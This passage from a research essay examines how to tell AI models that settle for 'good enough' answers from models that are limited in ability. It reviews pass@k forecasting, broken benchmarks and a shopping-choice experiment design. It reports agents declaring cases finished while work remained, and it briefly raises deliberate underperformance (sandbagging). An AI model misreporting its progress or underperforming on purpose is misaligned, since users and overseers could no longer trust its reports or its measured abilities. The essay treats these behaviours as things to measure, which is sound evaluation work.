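They tested the method on existing data with 10,000 attempts per problem. In one comparison, each forecast used only 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem on average. Across the models and three datasets, the beta-binomial forecasts were the closest to the true values. But real difficulties may not follow a beta distribution, in which case the forecast can stay wrong however many attempts it uses. The method also assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply to a model that revises its earlier answers.

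### What a fixed number of attempts leaves open

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that this difficulty is not specific to one method. Suppose an experiment makes n attempts at each of many problems and records how many problems had no successes, one success, and so on. These counts determine pass@k for every k up to n. For larger k, they generally determine only a range of possible values, and adding more problems never narrows that range to a single value.

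This is because n attempts per problem let us estimate only the averages of p, p<sup>2</sup> and so on up to p<sup>n</sup>. The failure rate after k attempts depends on averages up to p<sup>k</sup>. Adding problems makes the existing estimates more precise, but estimating higher averages requires more attempts per problem.

Take two benchmarks and make two attempts at each problem. On the even benchmark, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the split benchmark, a quarter of the problems are impossible, perhaps because of faulty answer keys, and the rest have p = 2/3. The split benchmark gives no successes on 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3 of problems, one success on 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3, and two on the remaining 1/3. The even benchmark also gives a third of each. No number of problems could distinguish them, but their futures are very different:

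| k | pass@k, even benchmark | pass@k, split benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 75.0% |

The split benchmark has a true ceiling at 75 per cent, while the even one keeps improving towards 100. A third attempt at each problem would distinguish them. The even benchmark would have equal shares of problems with zero, one, two and three successes, and the split one would have shares of 28, 17, 33 and 22 per cent. But other pairs of benchmarks have the same shares after three attempts and differ only after more, and Singh and Singh construct a pair that still matches after 64.

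They also used Brown and colleagues' data to calculate what 16 or 64 attempts per problem could reveal about the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and compared this with the estimate from all 10,000 attempts.

| Problems and model | Estimate from 10,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
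| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the first row is compatible both with a model that solves almost everything and with one that leaves a sixth of the problems unsolved. With 64 attempts, the ranges are narrow in all four cases, but this depends on how the difficulties are distributed. For the even benchmark, the top of the range would still be 22 per cent higher than the bottom. The ranges also assume an unlimited supply of problems. The first row has only 128, so chance variation in the counts adds uncertainty.

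A beta-binomial forecast gives a single number where the counts alone give a range, because it assumes a particular distribution. On GSM8K, the method predicted that 0.001 per cent of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which is at least 85 times too low. Nearly all the failures there came from one very hard problem. The model solved every other problem on more than a fifth of its attempts, and no beta distribution describes that mixture well. In the other three cases, the method somewhat overestimated failure.

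To find out whether pass@k levels off by k = 1,000, an experimenter should make 1,000 attempts at each of a modest number of problems rather than a few attempts at each of many. If that costs too much, the report should give any forecast with the range of values consistent with the observed counts.

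## Separating inability from a decision to stop

Four limits on what a model can do, or on what its task allows, can look like satisficing, and each has its own test.

| Limit | Test | Result that fits this limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot produce or find a better option | put a better option in front of it | it takes the option |
| It cannot recognise a better option | ask which of two options is better | it picks the worse one, or guesses |
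| It cannot keep track of many options | supply notes or smaller groups | its choices improve |
| No better score exists | have an expert or a stronger system look for one | they find none |

A model that deliberately performs below its ability could produce any of these results.

### Planting a better option

Suppose a shopping assistant has to find the lowest total price for one model of headphones and settles on a $64 offer. Before it pays, the experimenter adds a $52 offer to the page it is reading. If the assistant switches, it can recognise a better price and will act on it, so it missed cheaper offers earlier because it did not come across them. The switch does not show whether it was willing to keep searching, because an assistant that had searched as hard as it could and one that would never have opened another listing would both take the $52 offer.

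The new offer must appear where the assistant will certainly see it. In other trials the experimenter should add an offer of $75, which a chooser that prefers the newest listing would also take.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulated cases, each with a planted plan, in which an agent helps a patient get care by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Fourteen models left 1,053 runs incomplete, and in 71 per cent of these the agent declared the case finished while required work remained. Only 219 runs reached the limit of 150 actions. The agents could see how many actions they had left, so being unaware of the budget does not explain why they stopped.

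Two of the models then received a route known to work. The share of runs that reached every required outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8 to 91.5 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0 to 97.2 per cent for Muse Spark 1.2. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that these models mainly struggle to find a route, since they can usually follow one.

The models could evidently do the work, and they might have found the route themselves if they had kept going. A complete route shows an agent how much remains, which would help an agent that tends to stop too soon. Without the route, all 87 of Gemini's incomplete runs ended before the action limit. Making those runs continue without the route would show whether Gemini could find the rest itself.

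Some agents also seem to have mistakenly believed they had finished. Of 717 closing reports that clearly claimed completion, 32 per cent came from incomplete runs. The agents had no list of the required outcomes, so this mistake does not imply a low standard.

### Asking for a direct comparison

If the assistant keeps the $64 offer, the experimenter can ask a saved copy of it which offer costs less. If the copy answers "$64", the assistant cannot tell which offer is better, perhaps because it misread a delivery charge. If the copy answers "$52", the assistant recognised the better offer but didn't take it, as we would expect from a satisficer.

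A model's own judgement about whether to keep searching doesn't prove why it stopped, because models do not always act on their judgements. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* found this for decisions to stop searching, and cites earlier work that found it for decisions to use a tool at all. The experimenter should also let the assistant switch options without extra work, such as filling in the order form again.

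One comparison is too few, since a model that guesses is right half the time. With 20 different pairs, guessing would give 15 or more right answers only about 2 per cent of the time. Each pair should appear in both orders across the trials. Even a perfect score shows only that the model can recognise the better of two offers when asked to compare them side by side, which is easier than noticing the better one during a long search.

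Researchers usually find that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In an experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a small model learned to recognise valid Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once) but generated no correct ones. But *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which models were better at writing the expected results for software tests than at judging which were correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites another that found no advantage for checking when Qwen-2 answered factual questions. The experimenter therefore has to measure recognition on the task being tested.

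### Supplying notes

A model that loses track may forget a better offer it has already seen. The experimenter can give it a running table of the listings it has opened and their prices. If its choices improve, memory was probably part of the problem. The table may also remind the model that many listings are still unopened, so the control group should see the number of unopened listings without the table. For large menus, regrouping the options serves a similar purpose to the table.

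The program should write the notes, because a model's own notes can lead it to stop early. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two models computer-security tasks with up to 16 verifiable goals each and a limit of 2,000 turns. When the history grew too long, the model summarised it and restarted from the summary. After restarting from a summary that described a goal as impossible, DeepSeek-V4-Flash next tried to stop after 66 turns on average, compared with 116 turns after other summaries. Hard tasks could explain both the summaries' pessimism and the earlier attempts to stop, but the pessimism was sometimes wrong. DeepSeek later reached the goal in about 11 per cent of the cases where a summary had described it as impossible, and the other model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, did so in about 14 per cent.

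Kang and colleagues then had the models record these verdicts as unproven and summarise the history whenever they kept trying to stop. On the easier half of the tasks, MiMo's score rose from 53.3 to 67.0 per cent, but this comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

### When no better score exists

The best time to check a task's ceiling is when building the task. For each case in BABA-Bench, a program found a route to every required outcome and then replayed it with only the tools and information that an agent would have. A solution therefore existed in all 47 cases, yet in two of them all 14 models failed in all three of their runs. If an expert or a stronger system finds a better answer, the old score was not the ceiling, but if they fail to find one, a better answer may still exist.

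An agent's persistence is also poor evidence that an answer exists. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks that they lacked the tools to complete. The agents often kept going anyway, and runs that ended in failure used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs in which the agent stopped early.

A plateau can also come from limits on what the task allows an agent to change. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent's first six ideas for improving a model brought large gains and the next 29 brought very little, although it never stopped proposing more. Its results improved substantially again only after a person widened the range of changes it could make.

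#### Faulty mathematics problems

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how faulty tasks can be mistaken for a limit of the models. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), running GPT-5 32 times raised the share of problems solved at least once from 29 to 46 per cent. The gain from each doubling of the number of runs shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5, and Epoch AI estimated a ceiling below 50 per cent. Epoch AI also made 100 further attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all failed.

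Epoch AI pointed out that such runs don't show whether a problem is impossible or just very hard. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Each of the ten problems was attempted 132 times, and 132 attempts at a problem this hard would all fail 88 per cent of the time.

For all models together, Epoch AI estimated a ceiling below 70 per cent. It allowed what it considered a cautious 10 per cent for faulty problems and attributed the other 20 per cent to the models' limits. That allowance was far too small, because an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed after human review, which together make up 42 per cent of the original 350.

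Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the corrected set and that rankings were similar. Errors in the problems therefore caused part of the old ceiling. Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the main tiers, but it is a much newer model than GPT-5, so the difference between its score and the old estimate does not measure the effect of the corrections.

#### Faulty programming tasks

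In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a panel of five software engineers per task judged 249 broken.

This does not imply a ceiling of 70 per cent, since frontier models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent. Some faults, such as tests that require details the prompt never mentions, make correct solutions fail. But other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass and scores rise. The ceiling depends on the share of tasks that no sound solution can pass. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put that share at 15 to 24 per cent, which would mean a ceiling between 76 and 85 per cent.

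Faulty tasks keep every model's score below about the same level, which an observer might mistake for a shared threshold. The experimenter should check whether strong models fail the same tasks and, if they do, have experts review those tasks first.

### Giving up on hard problems

Stopping too soon and reaching a limit can both happen in one run. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the agents chose to stop before the budget ran out in more than 92 per cent of ordinary runs. When the program made them continue, the average number of goals reached rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo, so the first stop had often come too early. But DeepSeek's average gain fell from 1.57 goals between turns 101 and 200 to 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then it was trying to stop on 42 per cent of its turns, and letting it stop would have lost far fewer goals.

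A satisficer with a fixed threshold should work longer on harder problems, because acceptable answers are rarer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models worked longer only up to a certain difficulty. On puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to reason less, although they were well below their token limits. Giving the models the solution algorithm did not help, and Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had reached a limit in their reasoning.

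*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models decided to cut long answers short. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with nine disks takes 511 moves, or roughly 5,000 tokens, far below the 64,000-token limit. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long", and they could write a short program that solves the puzzle. But a model's stated reason may not be the real one, and a model that can write the program may still be unable to carry out 511 moves correctly. An experimenter could ask for 50 moves at a time and supply the current position before each batch. If the model still makes mistakes, the length of the answer was not the only problem.

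Some of the failures may also have come from impossible puzzles. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and for larger groups the boat holds three. A classical result is that at most five pairs can cross in such a boat, so we cannot infer anything about the model from a score of zero with six or more pairs.

Models also seem to give up sooner on hard mathematics. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compares failed runs at four levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, and two other models showed a similar fall. The paper suggests that models abandon lines of reasoning more quickly on hard problems. This does not fit a fixed threshold, but it could fit a maximiser with search costs, like McCall's discouraged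 worker.

### Comparing weaker and stronger models

If limited ability causes a plateau, a stronger model should plateau higher. If a fixed threshold causes it, a stronger model with the same threshold should stop at the same standard and reach it with less effort.

For example, a satisficer might submit the first draft it writes that is worth at least 0.8. If its drafts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it writes five on average, and its submissions average 0.9. A stronger model with the same threshold and drafts spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 writes only 2.5 on average, and its submissions still average 0.9. But if the stronger model's drafts run from 0.5 to 1.5, its submissions average 1.15 with the same threshold. The experimenter should therefore compare the drafts that each model accepts and rejects, as well as the averages.

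In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 appears to have been limited by ability. It solved 13 of the 16 hardest mazes at both low and medium reasoning effort, while GPT-5.5 solved all 16 at medium effort. The difference of three mazes could be chance, though. Mazes are also a weak test of satisficing, because each one is either solved or not.

Comparing models is an imperfect test mainly because training can change a model's threshold as well as its ability. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) gave two models of the same size 12 hours to combine views of a scene into one three-dimensional model. The base model, Qwen3.5-27B, stopped after 12.1 minutes and rated its result excellent. A version trained on long computer tasks kept looking for improvements. If the second model scores higher, the reason could be greater skill, a higher threshold or both. The base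 model may also have stopped early without having a low threshold, because its own measure of quality could miss surfaces visible only from other viewpoints.

One way around this is to keep the same model and make the task easier, for instance by giving the model better starting material. Differences in training then cannot explain any difference in where the model stops, although it may still adjust its threshold to the easier task.

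### Changing the instruction

The experimenter can also ask the assistant for "any pair under $70" in some trials and "the cheapest pair you can find" in others. If it opens five listings in the first case, and opens thirty and finds lower prices in the second, then it was able to search further in the first case and its stopping rule can change. But it has followed both instructions, so neither result shows what it would have done without them. A third group of trials could ask it to "buy a pair", but that would only show how it interprets those words.

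If the instruction makes no difference, the assistant may be unable to do better, or it may have ignored the request. The instruction also has to address how good an answer must be before the assistant stops. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an agent settled on the first defensible explanation under both the original prompt and one reworded to ask it to borrow ideas from other fields. This does not show how the agent would respond to a request for the best explanation. The agent did continue when an outside program prevented it from stopping. In one run, the extra search still ended with the original method, so stopping early would have made little difference to the outcome.

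Existing prompts often contain a stopping rule. In its FrontierMath prompt, Epoch AI tells the model to submit its answer "when you are confident in your answer", so a model that stops once it is confident, with most of its tokens left, is following the instructions.

A model may also stop because it thinks it is the user's turn. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max stopped a research task after about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no code, and said it was ready for the next instruction. It may have expected a person to reply. The experimenter should therefore tell the model that nobody will answer and that it has to deliver the finished result.

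## Combining the tests: a worked design and how to read its results

*MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, compares two ways of shopping for a moisturiser. GPT-5-mini opened the first listing, at $19.99, and bought it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash went back, opened other listings and bought the fifth, at $13.45. In the caption, *MemoryArena* calls GPT-5-mini's behaviour satisficing and that of the other two models optimising.

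Both labels may be right, but the runs do not establish either. GPT-5-mini could have a habit of taking the first slot, or it could be a maximiser that counts each click as a large loss. The other agents bought the last listing we see them open, as a satisficer with a price limit of $15 would. Their comment on the first listing, "Good, but check others", counts against the satisficer explanation. An experimenter has to combine several of the tests described so far to tell these explanations apart, and a small team can do so in a few hundred runs.

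### The design

The assistant chooses from numbered listings and has to open a listing to see its value. It can buy any listing it has opened, and its score is the value of the listing it buys minus a penalty for each one it opened. Every run starts from an empty context.

1. Draw 20 sets of forty values, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and put each set in random order. Tell the assistant the distribution and that the order is random.
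2. Use each full set as a menu of forty and its first five listings as a menu of five.
3. Run every menu in its original order and in reverse, once with a charge of 0.02 per listing and once with 0.005. This takes 160 runs.
4. Replace the first value in each menu of forty with 0.999, and run the menu in both orders at the charge of 0.02. The planted option comes first in one run and last in the other. This takes 40 more runs.
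5. Log every listing opened, the purchase and the reason the run ended.

Before the first run, the team should write down what each rule predicts for every condition.

Knowing the distribution lets the experimenter interpret failures. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that when an agent learns across related tasks, an apparent failure to adapt has no clear meaning unless the experimenter knows the structure the agent should discover.

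Testing every charge at every menu size also matters, because the effect of one can depend on the other. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment with lotteries in which people took longer over larger menus, and the increase was steeper when the cost was higher.

de Lara and Dean took two precautions worth copying. People had to answer five questions about the instructions, and anyone who got one wrong more than twice could not take part. There was also a delay of about three seconds after each option appeared, to discourage people from uncovering everything first and reading it afterwards. Even so, the uncovered options, like the listings in an assistant's log, are only an upper limit on what the chooser considered.

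### Four simulated choosers

Simulating the rival rules first costs almost nothing. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) recommends it because some problems with a design are obvious from simulated data alone. Here we can work out the averages exactly for four choosers that read from the top and make no errors:

- The free-search maximiser opens everything and takes the best, ignoring the charge.
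- The satisficer takes the first option worth at least 0.8.
- The paying maximiser maximises value minus charges, so its threshold is 0.8 at a charge of 0.02 and 0.9 at a charge of 0.005.
- The eight-option reader takes the best of the first eight options and ignores the rest.

| Chooser | 5 options, charge 0.02 | 40 options, charge 0.02 | 40 options, charge 0.005 | Takes the best of 40, charge 0.02 |
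|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-search maximiser | 0.833 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 100% |
| Satisficer | 0.824 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 14% |
| Paying maximiser | 0.824 | 0.900 | 0.949 | 14% |
| Eight-option reader | 0.833 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 20% |

At a charge of 0.02, the satisficer and the paying maximiser behave identically, as the reservation-value equation implies, so the design needs the second charge to tell them apart.

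In the simulation, the averages clearly distinguish only the free-search maximiser. With forty options, the satisficer and the reader differ by only 0.011, and the team would need about 840 menus for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Even the free-search maximiser does not maximise the score it was given, since at the higher charge, opening forty listings takes 0.80 off its score and leaves a net result of 0.176.

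### Separating the choosers

#### The paying maximiser and the satisficer

Cutting the charge to 0.005 raises only the paying maximiser's average, but the individual choices are more informative than the averages. At the lower charge, half of the satisficer's purchases are worth between 0.8 and 0.9. The paying maximiser buys in that range only if it has opened all forty listings and found nothing above 0.9, which happens on about 1.5 per cent of menus. The probability that the satisficer's purchases fall outside that range on five menus in a row is less than one in 30.

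A real model may fail to respond to the charge because it cannot work out what the charge implies. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a version of Weitzman's problem. One of three boxes held a prize. The model could check a box or commit to one, and each check reduced its eventual reward by a known factor. The table shows how often the model followed the optimal policy in 100 problems.

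| | Reasoned before acting | Did not reason |
|---|---|---|
| Given each box's probability | 94% | 20% |
| Not given the probabilities | 23% | 11% |

The bottom row is unsurprising, since the best policy depends on probabilities the model did not have. The top row is more useful because it shows that the model rarely found the best policy without reasoning first, even when it had all the information it needed.

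In another of their tasks, an agent had to load a data file in an unknown format. It could test its assumptions about the format first or run its code straight away. Without estimates of the likely formats, the agent always tested first, whatever the relative cost, even after reinforcement learning. An agent that ignores costs can therefore search too much as well as too little, so indifference to the charge is not by itself evidence of satisficing.

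The team should state the distribution, let the model reason, and check separately that the model understands the charge. For example, the team could ask a saved copy of the assistant whether an option worth 0.85 after two openings leaves a higher score than one worth 0.95 after nine. The first is better at a charge of 0.02 per opening (0.81 against 0.77), and the second is better at 0.005 (0.905 against 0.84).

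#### The eight-option reader

A reader that opens only eight listings can be identified from the log, because it stops after eight whatever it has found, while the satisficer stops as soon as it sees a value of at least 0.8. De Lara and Dean used the same contrast to rule out the possibility that people decided in advance how many options to look at.

The log would not show that a model had opened all forty listings but taken in only the first eight. On small menus, reversing the order of the options would distinguish this model from a satisficer. With five options, this model makes the same choice in both orders, while the satisficer changes its choice on the 26 per cent of menus where at least two options reach its threshold. With forty options, both change their choice almost every time.

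The reader also has no minimum standard. On 17 per cent of forty-option menus, the first eight options are all below 0.8, and the reader buys one of them anyway. The satisficer almost never buys an option below 0.8 on a menu that long.

A more direct test is to improve an option that only some of the choosers would consider. Suppose the second option on a menu of forty is worth 0.85 and all the others are worth less than 0.8. The experimenter then raises the value of one of those others to 0.95.

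| Chooser | 7th raised, charge 0.02 | 7th raised, charge 0.005 | 20th raised, charge 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-search maximiser | takes the 7th | takes the 7th | takes the 20th |
| Satisficer | takes the 2nd | takes the 2nd | takes the 2nd |
| Paying maximiser | takes the 2nd | takes the 7th | takes the 2nd |
| Eight-option reader | takes the 7th | takes the 7th | takes the 2nd |

No two rows are the same, so without errors these three runs would identify the chooser. Using 20 such menus adds 60 runs. The averages should exclude these results, because random draws would almost never produce menus like these.

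The test cannot distinguish a free-search maximiser from a satisficer with a very high threshold. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.97, for example, finds nothing acceptable on any of these menus, so it opens every option and takes the best. The team can rule out a threshold only if some menu places an option that meets it before a better one.

Regrouping shows whether limited reading is the cause. If the experimenter splits the forty options into eight groups of five and then offers the eight winners in their original order, the reader can read every menu in full. Its average rises from 0.889 to 0.976, while the satisficer's stays at 0.900. Groups of ten would work less well because the reader would miss the last two options in each group and average 0.970. Small groups are safer because the experimenter doesn't know the reader's limit beforehand.

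#### The planted option

All four choosers take the planted listing worth 0.999 when it comes first. When it comes last, only the free-search maximiser takes it, except on rare menus where the satisficer or the paying maximiser finds nothing acceptable earlier. A chooser that rejects the planted listing when it comes first is misreading the values or following some other rule, and its results on the remaining tests will be hard to interpret. A chooser that always buys the first listing passes this check, but it can be identified on the ordinary menus, where it also buys first listings worth 0.1.

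#### Finding good options and choosing them

A real assistant may open the best listing and then buy another. Mittal and colleagues separate the similar abilities of gathering information and using it by having one agent gather experience and another act on that history. In the same way, a simple program can buy the most valuable listing in the assistant's log. If the program does much better than the assistant, the assistant found good listings but chose poorly among them. If the two do equally well and both fall short of 0.976 on menus of forty, the loss comes from the search.

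### How strong the evidence is

Over 20 menus of 40 listings, the free-search maximiser takes the best option every time and the satisficer about three times. Real choosers make mistakes, so suppose each picks a listing at random on 10 per cent of menus. The maximiser then takes the best option with probability 0.9 + 0.1/40 = 0.9025, and the satisficer with probability 0.9 × 0.142 + 0.1/40 = 0.1303.

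Now suppose the assistant takes the best option on 18 of the 20 menus. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable this result is under one account than under the other:

(0.9025/0.1303)<sup>18</sup> × (0.0975/0.8697)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>

The maximiser is about 17 trillion times more likely than the satisficer to produce this result. Each best choice multiplies the ratio by 6.9 and each miss divides it by 8.9, so three best choices in a row give a ratio of more than 300 to 1.

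This calculation requires independent menus. Runs that reuse the same forty values in reverse order or at another charge do not provide the same kind of evidence as a new menu, so the team should not multiply the results of all the runs together.

#### A threshold that rises with the menu

The huge ratio counts only against a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8. In the experiment with students, thresholds rose with menu size, so that a typical menu held about one acceptable option. A satisficer like that would have a threshold of 0.8 with five options and 0.975 with forty. It takes the best of forty 85 per cent of the time, or 77 per cent with the same rate of random errors. For 18 best choices out of 20, the ratio becomes

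(0.9025/0.7705)<sup>18</sup> × (0.0975/0.2295)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 3.1

A ratio of 3 to 1 is weak evidence. The averages don't help either, since without errors this satisficer's is 0.974 and the maximiser's is 0.976. If the chooser is a maximiser, reaching 100 to 1 from best choices alone would take about 78 menus on average.

The team therefore has to define satisficing beforehand. If it gives the fixed threshold and the rising one equal weight, the ratio in favour of the maximiser is about 6. The rising threshold accounts for almost all of the data's probability under satisficing.

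The inspection log is far more informative here. The satisficer with the rising threshold opens about 25 of the forty listings on average and stops before the last one on 63 per cent of menus. The free-search maximiser always opens all forty. A model that stops early with such a high threshold could still be a maximiser with a very small search cost of its own, so the team would also have to check how it responds to the charge.

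#### The kind of error

The assumption that choices are random on a tenth of menus is convenient but often poor. Caplin and colleagues rejected this kind of error for their student subjects because it makes large mistakes as likely as small ones.

The kind of error matters a great deal on large menus. Suppose a maximiser opens everything but misjudges each value, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the errors follow the extreme-value distribution that Caplin and colleagues used to model calculation errors, the maximiser takes the best of forty options only about 56 per cent of the time, or on 11 menus out of 20. Under the random-pick assumption, 11 best choices favour the maximiser by only 5 to 1, and 10 favour the satisficer by 13 to 1. The team could easily mistake a chooser that had compared every option for a satisficer.

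Using the rank of every choice, instead of only whether it was the best, reduces this problem, because when an imprecise maximiser misses the best option, it chooses one closer to the top than a satisficer does when it misses.

The error rate may also depend on the size of the menu. Among de Lara and Dean's menus that contained something better than the default, people uncovered a better option but kept the default on 8 per cent of two-option menus and 19 to 21 per cent of larger ones. Some of these people may not have read what they uncovered. The team should estimate errors separately for menus of five and forty, measuring them against the program that buys the best listing in the log.

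### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that the assistant passes the check with the planted option unless it says otherwise.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Opens everything and takes the best in both orders, at both charges | maximises the value of the option and treats looks as free; a threshold above the tested values remains possible |
| Stops at the first value above about 0.8, at both menu sizes and both charges, and understands the charge | satisficer with a fixed threshold |
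| Stops at the first value above 0.8 at a charge of 0.02 and above 0.9 at 0.005 | maximiser that counts search costs |
| Has a higher threshold on larger menus, and the same one at both charges | satisficer whose threshold depends on the menu |
| Responds to a better 7th option but not a better 20th, and improves with regrouping | compares options but takes in only part of a long menu |
| Stops after the same number of listings whatever it has found | fixed number of looks, either planned or imposed by the software |
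| Keeps one threshold at both charges, but fails the questions about the charge | undetermined: a satisficer, or a maximiser that misunderstands the cost |
| Opens the best listing but often buys another | undetermined until the team has measured its errors |
| Passes over the planted option in first place | undetermined: the model may not be reading the values |
| Levels off at 0.900, with one charge and no log | undetermined: a satisficer and a paying maximiser both predict it |
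| Reaches the page or token limit on many runs | undetermined: the limit may have ended the search |

An assistant may also show one pattern on menus of five options and another on menus of forty. The team should then report a conclusion for each menu size instead of a single label for the model.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to check the conclusion and to try explanations that the team did not consider:

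- The model's exact version, its reasoning and temperature settings, and the program around it, including any limit on steps or on how much of a page it passes to the model.
- The full instructions, with what they told the model about the distribution, the order and the charges.
- All the menus, including the planted and altered ones.
- The written predictions and their date, with any departures from the plan. De Lara and Dean, for example, disclosed that their registered plan had described one variable wrongly, and gave results for both versions.
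- For each run, the listings opened in order, the value, rank and position of the purchase, the best value opened, and the reason the run ended.
- Every excluded run and the reason for excluding it.
- The assumed kind and rate of errors, and a likelihood ratio for each rival account, including those that the data failed to rule out.
- The analysis code and raw logs. Caplin and colleagues have made the data from their student experiments public, so a team can try its code on real choices before it pays for any model runs.
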